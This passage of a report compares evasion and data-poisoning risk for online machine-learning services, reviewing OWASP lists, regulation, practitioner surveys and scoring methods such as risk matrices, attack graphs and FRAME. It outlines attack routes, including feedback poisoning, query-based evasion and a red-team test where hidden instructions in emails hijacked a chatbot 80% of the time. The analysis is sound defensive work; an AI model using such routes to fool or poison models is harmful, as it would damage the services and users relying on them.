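| 8. Model skewing | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The last column is a product calculated for this report. By that measure, number 8 ties with number 1 and scores twice as high as number 2. This comparison may be meaningless, because the notes beside some of the impact scores describe how much skill the attacker needs rather than how much harm follows. OWASP labels each set of scores as a sample based on one scenario and tells readers that the real risk depends on their own system. Anyone who reads the list as a ranking is therefore relying on the entry numbers alone.

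How the draft divides up poisoning matters more to an online application. In the data poisoning entry, the attacker has access to the training data. In one scenario, somebody poisons a spam classifier by breaking into the storage system or bribing the people who label the emails. The recommended defences include encryption, access controls and separating training data from live data. A webmail service could adopt all of these and still train its filter on a spammer's false "not spam" reports.

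The list covers false feedback under model skewing, the term Bursztein used for the attacks on Gmail. Its advice there, which includes cleaning feedback before training on it and comparing predictions with outcomes, is closer to what the webmail service needs. An operator who reads only the top of the list will miss this entry, which describes the service's main poisoning risk.

Lists can lose entries when other organisations adapt them. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, publishes an AI governance framework whose page *OWASP ML Security Top 10* links to OWASP's entries, including data poisoning but not input manipulation or model skewing. The framework may cover those two attacks under other headings, but a bank that used the page as a checklist would not be reminded of evasion, which probably does the most harm to its fraud detector.

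The list for language models does rank its entries. In the 2026 edition, prompt injection, the entry nearest to evasion, is first and data and model poisoning is fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. ReversingLabs attributes poisoning's drop to the rise of "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. Excessive agency is the risk that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires.

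Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that a vote by practitioners counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for about 25%. For poisoning, the project's leaders, Lambros and Wilson, relied on the vote alone. An operator who follows this list is using a rule based on other people's experience.

The most awkward mismatch between votes and incidents is prompt injection, which would not make the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the same argument could justify a high vote for any threat with a low count, and testing it would require figures on the attacks that teams block. Most of the records are also reports of software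 flaws rather than attacks.

By contrast, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* quotes the project's conclusion that misinformation, meaning false answers that a person or program acts on, happens "more often than the vote assumes". Practitioners voting on security risks may give less weight to failures that need no attacker. This tendency could also affect how they see evasion.

### Laws and official guidance

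Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err, also called adversarial examples or model evasion. It does not rank these attacks, and it requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them, so providers still have to work out which measures suit their systems.

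The article also covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This requirement addresses the retraining loop as a source of bias, not as a route for attackers.

As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider should therefore take the date from the amended law, since older compliance guides may be out of date. The duties do not apply to many online applications. Spam filters and review screens are not normally high-risk, and the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

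ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI systems, with 13 principles that run from design to the disposal of old models and data. One principle requires developers and operators to analyse threats. Its examples of attacks to consider are data poisoning, model inversion (recovering private information from a model's answers) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Evasion is not among them. The requirements distinguish what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, so they rank the measures but not the threats.

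In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. It covers three main areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It discusses poisoning at some length, including the purchase of expired domains that Carlini and colleagues tested, and recommends measures including digital signatures and records of where data came from. Evasion is not one of the three areas because the guidance is about data security, not because the agencies necessarily consider evasion less dangerous.

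None of these three documents helps a marketplace choose between a release check and account limits if it can afford only one. Some lists refer readers to a risk assessment for that reason. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a longer catalogue of threats and controls, groups threats by where the attack takes place rather than by how much harm it does, and includes a step in which readers estimate likelihood and impact themselves.

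### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

The most direct evidence of what practitioners fear is several years old. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Of these, 18 had more than 1,000 employees and 22 were in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. The researchers, all from Microsoft, went through a list of 11 attacks and asked each organisation which one would affect it most.

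| Attack chosen | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |

The other five attacks, including adversarial examples in the physical world, got no votes. Backdoors count as poisoning under the definitions used here, so poisoning beat evasion by 14 votes to two.

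The column adds up to 29, but the 28 organisations had one vote each, so at least one figure must be wrong. The counts of unprepared firms do not agree either. Kumar and colleagues first report that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning, and later that 22 of 25 did, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. The first figure may come from adding those three to the 22, but failing to answer is not the same as lacking tools. The true share is between 79% and 89%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. One vote more or less would not change the ranking of poisoning and evasion either.

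Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, so most of the votes were first impressions of attacks the interviewers had just described. One security analyst thought the subject looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Experience with other software sometimes misled the interviewees. Many security analysts were used to big companies testing their ordinary software, so they assumed that popular machine-learning libraries came with protection against these attacks.

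### How concern changed by 2022

Grosse and colleagues also measured concern in their survey of 139 practitioners. Participants read a short description of each attack, without its name, and rated its relevance to their work on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". Poisoning averaged 2.37 and evasion 1.99 (p = 0.05). If practitioners were equally concerned about both, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

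Grosse and colleagues could not randomise the order of the questions, and suspect that participants grew tired. Their averages fit that suspicion closely.

| Order | Attack described | Mean relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoning | 2.37 |
| 2 | Evasion | 1.99 |
| 3 | Backdoor | 1.76 |
| 4 | An invented attack, included as a check | 0.26 |
| 5 | Membership inference | 1.71 |
| 6 | Model stealing | 1.71 |

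Apart from the invented attack, no attack scored higher than one that came before it. Backdoors scored lower than evasion, which suggests that practitioners have no special fear of tampered training data.

The averages also seem to include people who gave no rating. The spread around them is wider than a four-point scale allows, so the researchers probably coded blank and "don't know" answers as a very low number. If more people skipped the later questions, that alone would pull the later averages down. Fewer people did explain their later ratings, with 120 explanations for poisoning, 103 for evasion and 85 for model stealing. Among those who gave an explanation, 58% considered poisoning relevant and 52% evasion, which is a much less impressive lead.

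Poisoning also led in an earlier question, and tiredness can't explain that lead. Before mentioning any attack, the survey asked participants to name their most pressing security challenges. Seven mentioned poisoning and three mentioned evasion. Both came up far less often than general concerns about data (52 mentions) and conventional security (35 mentions). The survey therefore supports a small lead for poisoning, far below the five-to-one ratio that Kumar and colleagues found.

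Poisoning's lead over evasion was smaller among people who knew more. The 40 participants with some training in attacks on machine learning rated poisoning at 2.88 and evasion at 2.65. The others rated both lower, at 2.17 and 1.73, and their gap was about twice as wide. The 15 answers from IT security companies averaged 3.0 and 2.73. These groups are small, and better-informed people may simply have left fewer blanks.

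To see what firms did about their concerns, Grosse and colleagues then counted how many of seven kinds of measure each had in place, such as documentation, incident response, security testing and keeping a human in the loop. The count tended to be higher in firms that had already suffered a circumvention, expected an attack in the next 12 months, or had used machine learning in production for longer. Company size made no difference.

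Firms that have been through an attack seem to do more about security. But the survey counted security measures without asking which attacks they were for, and a past "circumvention" could be a data breach or a crypto-miner, so we can't tell from it whether firms hit by evasion chose defences against evasion. Past circumventions also did not predict concern about any particular attack, although people who expected to become a target were more concerned about both poisoning and evasion.

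*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, a 2022 interview study by Bieringer and colleagues, gives one reason why experience is an imprecise guide. Its 15 participants often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, and they thought about the security of a whole workflow, whereas researchers think about a single model. The workflow view helps with online applications, because someone has to look at the whole workflow to see a retraining loop. It may also make practitioners think of poisoning first, since much of a workflow consists of collecting, storing and cleaning data.

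### Why firms fear the attack that is harder to mount

In the 2023 survey on access, outsiders could query about six times as many models as they could poison directly. In the surveys on fear, practitioners tended to worry more about poisoning. Different people answered each survey, so nobody has shown that individual practitioners are more afraid of the attack they are less exposed to, but the mismatch still needs explaining.

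Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning caught firms' attention because of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. Their evidence is one financial technology company that worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". That famous failure may well have shaped a few answers, but publicity alone does not explain the vote. Demonstrations that altered objects could fool image classifiers were also widely publicised, and the same interviewees found them striking, yet none voted for that attack. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the organisations having no cars or drones. If so, interviewees cared more about whether an attack could happen to their own business than about how vivid the story was.

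The wording of the question is a better explanation. Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect the organisation most, so the vote measures only impact, although their paper describes risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. In the invented marketplace, a successful poisoning campaign costs $400,000 and an accepted fake review costs $15. Its manager would rightly answer "poisoning", even while expecting evasion to cost more in an average month. Allowing each organisation only one vote exaggerates the effect, because an attack that every organisation ranked second would have scored zero.

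Wording explains less about the 2022 survey because that survey asked whether an attack was relevant, which participants could take to mean likely, harmful or both. In the OWASP vote, practitioners ranked prompt injection well above poisoning, which also suggests that the order depends on what people are asked and about which systems. But language models differ from the systems in the earlier surveys, so the change in order can't be attributed to the question alone.

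Poisoning can be the more severe attack, which may justify practitioners' fear of it and the 2020 vote. But the reasons practitioners gave offer little evidence that they had severity in mind. In the 2022 survey, nine participants who considered poisoning relevant mentioned its effect on performance, compared with 11 for evasion. Nine mentioned safety for poisoning and six for evasion, and four mentioned wrong decisions for each attack.

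Those written answers suggest another reason, which is that evasion often doesn't look like an attack. Six participants who considered evasion relevant did not regard it as a security problem, and one thought it might be "a case of overfitting", where a model learns its training examples too closely. Five of those who dismissed evasion confused it with tampering with training data. A disguised input that gets through resembles the mistakes a model makes every day, whereas poisoning obviously involves an attacker. An operator who treats evasion as a model quality problem will leave it out when asked about threats.

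Practitioners do consider access when they have to give reasons. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given by 14 people, was lack of access to the data, and one person who took poisoning seriously pointed out that many users shared data in the system. Some of the fear is probably justified, among firms whose training data is open to strangers. But 11 people dismissed evasion because they thought nobody outside could reach the inputs, which is never true of an online application.

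The question about effect best explains the lopsided vote of 2020, and question order may explain much of the smaller lead in 2022. Tay probably played a minor part. Neither survey asked participants which of the two attacks they thought more likely, so the results don't show that practitioners expect poisoning more often than evasion. A firm that polls its own staff should ask separately how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. According to Grosse and colleagues, a 2021 survey by Mirsky and colleagues came close to this by asking how profitable, harmful, detectable and achievable such attacks are.

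## Formal risk assessment for machine learning

A formal risk assessment is a documented procedure in which analysts list the threats to a system, rate each one's likelihood and severity separately, and rank the threats, so that someone else can check how they reached the ranking. Several research groups have adapted the procedure to machine learning. Two of the resulting methods score individual attacks, and both usually rank evasion above poisoning, though the order can depend on a detail of the arithmetic or on an assumption about who can access the training data.

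### The general procedure

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), also known as SP 800-30, sets out a procedure for any information system. Analysts first settle the purpose, scope and assumptions. They then conduct the assessment, report the results to the people who must decide, and keep the assessment up to date. Conducting it involves six tasks:

1. Identify the threat sources, rating each attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets.
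2. Identify the events those sources could cause.
3. Identify the vulnerabilities, and the conditions that make them more or less serious.
4. Rate the likelihood of each event.
5. Rate its impact.
6. Combine the two ratings into a level of risk.

The guide splits the likelihood of an attack into the chance that somebody starts it and the chance that it then does harm. Analysts can rate each on five levels from "very low" to "very high". One table combines these two ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that with impact. The guide offers the tables as examples for organisations to adapt.

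Combining ratings can give a different answer from combining numbers. In the invented marketplace, the chance of a false-complaint campaign was 4% a month, or about 39% a year, and a campaign had a 25% chance of working if it happened. On the guide's 0-to-100 scale, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79. If an analyst reads that scale as percentages, both chances are moderate, and the guide's table combines them into a moderate overall likelihood. But multiplying them gives just under 10%, which is "low" on the same scale. With a "high" impact, the guide's other table gives a moderate risk for the moderate likelihood and a low risk for the low one.

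The guide's sample events come from conventional security, such as phishing and malicious software, so a team needs another way to find attacks specific to machine learning.

### Finding threats with STRIDE

Microsoft developed STRIDE, a checklist for finding threats to software. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system, marks the places where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and asks which of the six threats could occur at each of them.

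The diagram is probably the most useful part for an online application. If the marketplace's analyst draws it accurately, it shows an arrow from buyers' reviews and complaints to the weekly training job. Asking whether someone could tamper with that data identifies poisoning as a threat.

In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapted the six STRIDE categories to machine learning. Tampering becomes poisoning the data or the model, information disclosure becomes recovering the training data, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The six phases of their method are scoping, listing assets, threat modelling, checking for vulnerabilities, penetration testing and reporting. They built a web tool that keeps each phase locked until the user finishes the one before.

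Evasion has no row in their version. A seller who disguises a fake review has not impersonated a model, altered training data or bypassed safety training, so an analyst who worked only from the six rows could leave out the attack that costs the marketplace most. The method does prescribe a tool for testing evasion, but that step comes after the analyst has listed the threats.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low. Their likelihood score depends on the attacker's resources and tools. An attack that needs large resources and has no public tools, such as poisoning a model's weights, scores 1. An attack that almost anyone can carry out with automated tools, such as typing a malicious instruction into a chatbot, scores 5. Applying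 the score of 1 to poisoning in general would badly underestimate its likelihood in the marketplace, where a false complaint takes one click.

They tried the method in a test environment on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They sent it 50 adversarial prompts, three times each, and 80% succeeded. They rated hidden instructions in emails at 4 × 5 = 20, critical. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped emails in markers that identify them as data, 15% of the attacks succeeded, and they lowered the rating to 2 × 5 = 10.

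The drop from 4 to 2 does not follow from their scale. The defence changed how often the attack worked, but not the attacker's tools or the skill required, so "likelihood" seems to mean different things in the two ratings. The paper also describes no attempt to adapt the prompts to the new defence. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that a single test case is a limitation and that the scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement. They leave it to future work to test whether different analysts would give the same scores.

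### What risk matrices get wrong

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood rating with an impact rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known criticism of these grids, Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. He also found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

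Evasion and poisoning often have that relationship, so the criticism matters more here than for many other pairs of threats. To see how a wrong order arises, suppose an analyst uses the 5 × 5 scoring above, with likelihood in steps of 20 percentage points and loss in steps of $20,000.

| | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 61% (rated 4) | $41,000 (rated 3) | 12 | High | $25,010 |
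| Threat B | 59% (rated 3) | $59,000 (rated 3) | 9 | Medium | $34,810 |

Threat A gets the higher label although its expected loss is over a quarter smaller, because the bands exaggerate a two-point difference in likelihood and hide an $18,000 difference in loss.

The choice of event can distort the result even more. If the marketplace's analyst rates one fake review, its likelihood is 5 and its impact, at $15, is 1. The score is therefore 5, which is labelled "low", even though evasion costs the marketplace $6,000 a month. Rating a whole month of fake reviews as one event would avoid this, but the matrix includes no instruction to do so.

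One reply is to redesign the scales so that each band covers a factor of ten and the analyst adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. A threat whose total is two or more steps higher then always has the larger expected loss, but a one-step lead can still be wrong by a factor of nearly ten. In the marketplace, a month of evasion falls in the 10% to 100% probability band and the $1,000 to $10,000 loss band, while a successful poisoning falls in the 1% to 10% and $100,000 to $1 million bands. Poisoning scores one step higher, although its expected loss is a third lower. An analyst who knows this margin would call the result a tie, which is about right given how uncertain the estimates are.

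A team can also reasonably use a matrix just to sort threats roughly, so that it can spend its time on the serious ones. This resembles the combined approach in the ISO/IEC guidelines, but it works only if the discarded threats are small. In the marketplace, rating the risk of single reviews would have discarded the larger threat.

Even if most operators have no figures, as defenders of ratings can also say, they can do better than ratings. An analyst who can rate a threat at 4 out of 5 must have some idea of what 4 means, and could write it down as the kind of range that The Open Group recommends, such as "between one campaign a year and one in eight years". Cox advised organisations to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them, but did not ask them to abandon matrices.

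### Weights from expert comparisons

To make such judgements more systematic, Bitton and colleagues built a severity score for attacks on machine learning, modelled on the scores that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. Its four parts are the access and knowledge the attacker needs, and the attack's impact, complexity and performance.

The weights came from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from comparisons of two items at a time. An expert judges, for example, which of two kinds of access is harder for an attacker to get, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. If one kind is three times as hard to get as a second and six times as hard as a third, the weights are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. A consistent expert should also judge the second kind twice as hard to get as the third.

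The process measures how inconsistent an expert's answers are, and the researchers asked experts to revise their answers whenever this measure exceeded 0.1. Grouping the items keeps the number of questions manageable. Comparing all 19 kinds of access and knowledge with one another would take 171 questions, but comparing kinds of access and kinds of knowledge separately takes 83. The researchers also divided these two groups further.

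Eight experts in adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity answered the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted anything over 0.6 as strong. The experts therefore had similar opinions, possibly because they had read the same papers.

| Attack | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Evasion by an attacker who sees only decisions | 7.9 |
| Evasion by an attacker who sees confidence scores | 7.6 |
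| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 6.9 |
| Indiscriminate poisoning, using a substitute model | 6.8 |
| Targeted poisoning, using a substitute model | 6.3 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 5.6 |

The severity score is closer to a measure of likelihood, as the term is used here. The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs and less to impact and success rate, so an attack scores highly mainly because it is easy to mount. The researchers attribute the low scores for poisoning to the need to write to the training set, and acknowledge its greater impact. But if a marketplace retrains on reviews, anyone who can submit a review can write to its training set. A single score for each technique cannot reflect that difference between applications.

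### Following an attack step by step

The same researchers' other contribution handles this problem better. It extends MulVAL, a program that draws attack graphs, which show every route by which an attacker could reach a goal in a particular system. Rules define what each step requires. For example, an attacker who can query the model and knows roughly what it does can attempt evasion. The program multiplies the probabilities of the conditions when a step needs all of them, and calculates the chance of at least one when any of them is enough.

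The example is a small company network in which the model retrains every hour on data from an internal store. An evader only has to send queries to the public prediction service. A poisoner has to break into the web server, use it to break into the data store, and plant the poison. Each step that exploits a vulnerability has a probability of 0.35, 0.61 or 0.71, depending on its difficulty, and other steps count as certain. Impact is 0.33 for tampering and 0.66 for tampering plus denial of service.

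| Route | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion through the public service | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning after two break-ins | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Poisoning through users' own data | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Bitton and colleagues calculated the first two rows and concluded that the company should deal with evasion first. The last row applies their method to a service that trains on what users submit, so a poisoner does not need to break in. Poisoning then ranks slightly above evasion because the diagram of the system has changed, although the attacker's techniques are the same. Attack graphs are therefore a good fit for online applications, provided that they include the retraining loop.

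The numbers are rough. The researchers borrowed the three probabilities from a scale for ordinary software flaws, but their printed rule for machine-learning attacks reverses the scale, giving a poorly performing attack 0.71. Their worked example uses 0.35, which makes more sense. With the printed value, poisoning after two break-ins would score 0.20, the same as evasion. The calculation also leaves out motive and cost, so it estimates a determined attacker's chance of success rather than the chance that anyone will attack.

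### Scoring defences instead of attacks

An assessment can also score an organisation's existing controls, such as data checks and access restrictions, instead of ranking attacks. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) have assessors value each asset from 1 to 100 and rate how much each control protects it and how well the organisation has implemented the control. These ratings produce protection scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Breier and colleagues considered pairwise comparisons like those Bitton and colleagues used, but dropped them because a practical assessment would need too many answers.

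Unlike the other methods, theirs includes a cost model in which the first and last stages of implementing a control are expensive and the middle is cheap. By their formula, the first 20% of quality costs 39% of the full price, the next 60% costs 22%, and the last 20% costs 39%. In their invented example with three controls, implementing them to 80%, 70% and 70% of full quality gave the best value.

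The calculation does not account for who might attack or how often. A marketplace could score well, or adopt the defences in OWASP's data poisoning entry, while strangers taught its model that honest reviews were fake. The method helps to find weak controls once an operator knows which attacks matter.

### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) is the most complete attempt to automate the ranking of attacks. Shabtai had also worked on the scoring system by Bitton and colleagues. FRAME is meant for people who know their own system but not adversarial machine learning, and its only manual step is a questionnaire.

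A FRAME user first chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and then answers a 33-question questionnaire. Eleven questions cover how harmful various failures would be, 18 cover the attacker's opportunities and the system's protections, and four cover the kind of model. A language model rewrites the questions to suit the application. For a model that scores reviews, for example, the question about tampering with training data asks how easily the attacker could get manipulated reviews into the training set. FRAME converts the answers about harm and opportunity into numbers between 0 and 1.

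**Feasibility.** The researchers listed 78 attacks, of which 56 are varieties of poisoning and five are evasion, and recorded which conditions each one depends on. FRAME multiplies the scores for those conditions:

F(a) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n conditions of attack a. It calculates this separately for digital attacks and for physical ones, such as placing an object in front of a camera. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the system gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. Special rules remove impossible attacks. If users never see confidence scores, for instance, every attack that relies on them scores zero.

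FRAME estimates an attack's success rate from papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences. A language model extracted the success rate reported for each attack. FRAME looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it relaxes the match step by step and averages the success rates it finds, giving closer matches more weight.

**The final score.** For each mode of attack, likelihood L is the rescaled feasibility multiplied by the success rate. FRAME combines the digital and physical likelihoods into the chance that at least one of them works, and then calculates

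score = 10 × L × I,

where I is an impact score based on the answers about harm.

### A review-scoring model and five other systems

The researchers tested FRAME on six real systems. Their main example will be familiar, since it is a model that scores the quality of product reviews on a shopping platform and so decides the order in which buyers see them. The chosen attacker can submit reviews by posing as a legitimate buyer. FRAME ranked these five attacks highest:

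1. Evasion by submitting variations of a review and watching where each one appears, 5.984.
2. Evasion using a substitute model trained on public reviews, 5.593.
3. Reviews designed to slow the model down, refined by timing how long each one takes to appear, 2.849.
4. Reviews designed to slow the model down, using a substitute model, 2.737.
5. Copying the model by querying it, 2.682.

No poisoning attack is on the list, so FRAME scored each of them at 2.682 or lower, less than half the score of the top-scoring evasion attack. Because the company's questionnaire answers are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether poisoning ranked low because the platform rarely retrains, because it checks its training data well, or because of the formula.

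The other five systems show that FRAME does not always rank poisoning low. The next table gives the highest score, and its position, for each kind of attack in the top five. The last column gives the overall accuracy rating, out of 10, from a panel of three experts.

| System | Evasion | Poisoning | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review scoring | 5.984 (1st) | None in top five | 9 |
| Malware detection in email | 7.48 (1st) | None in top five | 9 |
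| Traffic steering in a mobile network | 5.542 (3rd) | 7.0 (1st) | 10 |
| Ranking of product photographs | 7.48 (1st) | 4.694 (3rd) | 8 |
| Choosing which satellite beams to activate | 7.389 (1st) | 6.41 (2nd) | 10 |
| Matching products to searches | 5.984 (1st) | 3.655 (3rd) | 8 |

Poisoning attacks ranked first and second in the mobile network, where the attacker controls a group of infected phones and the system retrains on the traffic they send. The top-ranked attack was a backdoor planted with ordinary-looking, correctly labelled traffic.

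The experts' ratings average 9 out of 10. They also rated each of the top five attacks, averaging 9.2 for how well FRAME's score reflected the attack's real severity and 8.9 for relevance. The people who run each system were asked only whether they agreed with the ranking, and they did. The experts gave one notably low mark, 2 out of 10 for relevance, to an attack that would reconstruct training data from the product-search model, but FRAME had also scored that attack low, at 1.468.

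These ratings are weak evidence that the rankings are right. The experts saw FRAME's output before they judged it, and a plausible list with reasons attached is easy to agree with. They also discussed it together before filling in one questionnaire, so there is one group opinion for each system instead of three independent ones. They rated individual attacks only if FRAME had put them in its top five, so a poisoning attack wrongly ranked sixth would not have been rated. A stronger test would have the experts rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's list, or mix the real rankings with altered ones to see whether the experts could tell the difference.

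### Checking FRAME's arithmetic

**The impact formula contradicts its own description.** The text explains that impact rises with the number of harms and with their severity. The formula printed beside it is

I(a) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …,

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the severities. This falls as severity rises. An attack whose only harm has the maximum severity of 1 would get an impact of 0 and drop to the bottom of the ranking. The formula is probably missing a "1 −" in front of the product. With that added, harms of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.92 instead of 0.08.

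The published scores support this reading. The best evasion attack scored 7.48 on two systems and 5.984 on two others, and 5.984 is exactly 0.8 × 7.48. The corrected formula would produce this ratio if two owners had rated the harm at the top of the scale and two had rated it 0.8, with everything else the same. The software therefore probably uses the right formula, but anyone who rebuilds FRAME from the paper would get the order badly wrong.

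If only the harm rating differed, FRAME gave this kind of evasion the same likelihood, 0.748, for emails, photographs, reviews and product descriptions. That suggests a different problem, because an assessment tailored to each system would probably find some difference between fooling an image model and fooling a text model.

Each extra condition lowers an attack's feasibility score. In the researchers' list, digital evasion by trial and error depends on four conditions, while a typical poisoning attack with correct labels depends on eight. If every condition scores 0.8, evasion has a feasibility of 0.8⁴ = 0.41 and poisoning 0.8⁸ = 0.17, even though no single condition is harder for the poisoner to meet.

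Some penalty for each extra condition is fair, because it makes the attack harder, but multiplying treats the conditions as independent, and several of them tend to occur together. For example, a reviewer whose reviews enter the training set can also read thousands of similar reviews on the site, so obtaining similar data is hardly a separate obstacle. The number of conditions also depends on how finely the researchers divided them. Retraining counts twice for this attack, once for how often the system retrains and once for whether it starts from scratch. In the attack graphs by Bitton and colleagues, a condition that the attacker already meets has a probability of 1 and adds no penalty.

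Rescaling can then shrink or enlarge the penalty. Suppose again that every condition scores 0.8, and that the most demanding attack on the list has ten conditions. After rescaling, the evasion gets 1 and the poisoning gets 0.33. Now suppose the list includes an impossible attack, with a feasibility of zero. Zero has no logarithm, so FRAME adds a small constant first, but the paper does not give its value. If the constant is 0.01, the poisoning gets 0.77. If it is one in a million, the poisoning gets 0.93. The same poisoning attack on the same system can therefore score a third as high as evasion or almost as high, depending on the least feasible attack on the list and the value of the constant.

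**Scores from different systems are not comparable.** The most feasible attack on each system always gets 1, so a well-protected application and an open one can have the same top likelihood. An operator who runs both would learn which attack to expect on each, but not which application needs the money more. Shapira and colleagues still compare scores across systems, and suggest operators with several models could merge the results into one list ordered by severity. A model's place in that list would depend partly on how its weakest and strongest attacks compared.

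FRAME bases its estimates on published success rates, which differ from rates in the field because researchers report attacks that worked, against models they trained themselves. Many poisoning papers also assume more control over the training data than the survey on access found in practice. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in FRAME's collection, while attacks on availability, which include indiscriminate poisoning, make up only about 4% of its records. A manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. The calculation leaves out motive and cost. After the tests, the experts proposed adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs, because monitoring might catch an attacker who sends many.

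To show how a defence changes the ranking, the researchers multiply an attack's old score by its success rate against adversarially trained models. In their example, an attack that scores 6.0 and succeeds 30% of the time after the defence gets a new score of 1.8. But the old score already includes the success rate from before the defence, so this method counts success twice. If the earlier rate was 75%, the 6.0 came from 10 × 0.75 × 0.8, and replacing 0.75 with 0.30 gives 2.4.

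In the review-scoring case, the mistake does not change the ranking. FRAME's method lowers the leading evasion's score from 5.984 to 1.795. If the original success rate was 0.748, as the matching scores suggest, the score should fall to 2.4. Both values are below the top slowing attack's 2.849. With a weaker defence that let between 36% and 48% of evasions succeed, FRAME would wrongly move evasion out of first place.

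FRAME's adjustment for adversarial training can only lower an attack's score. Each attack is marked "yes" or "no" for whether adversarial training helps against it, and attacks marked "no" keep their old score. However, Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can make some backdoors much easier to plant, and FRAME cannot represent a defence that strengthens another attack.

Because of these flaws, FRAME's scores cannot show whether poisoning or evasion is the greater risk when the two are close. Its questionnaire is more useful. The operator must name one attacker and answer separate questions about access to training data, access to labels, and how often the model retrains. An operator who answers honestly will discover a retraining loop before FRAME produces a score.

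### Estimating damage by simulation

An operator can also estimate part of the risk by experiment. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, define risk as an expected loss. Damage requires an attack that fools the model and that nobody notices, so

P(damage) = P(success) × P(not noticed, given success).

To estimate this for a filter that blocks banned images, the operator takes a sample of banned images and runs on each one every attack that the expected attacker has the resources to carry out. If several attacks succeed on an image, the operator keeps the version with the smallest change, because an attacker who can't consult the moderators would assume that smaller changes are harder to spot. The operator then shows the altered images to a moderator. The estimate is the share of the sample that fools the model and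 gets past the moderator. Klemenc and Trittenbach show that this estimate is right on average for the chosen set of attacks and approaches the true value as the sample grows.

Including the chance of detection in a risk assessment can change which model is best. In an invented example, attacks fool model A on 90% of images, but only with changes that moderators catch 70% of the time. They fool model B on 70% of images, with subtler changes that moderators catch 40% of the time. The probability that an attack causes damage is therefore 27% for model A and 42% for model B, although comparing attack success rates alone would favour model B.

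Moderators are slow, and the operator would have to consult them again for every new model. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore propose estimating once how the chance of detection varies with the size of the change, and reusing the estimate for other models. This works only if size predicts what people notice. It may do so for faint changes to a picture, but a fake review can differ completely from any earlier one without arousing suspicion.

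The result is the chance that an attempted attack does damage, so the operator still has to estimate the number of attempts. The researchers also assume that the damage is equally large for every model, which is acceptable when choosing between models for one job but not when comparing evasion with poisoning.

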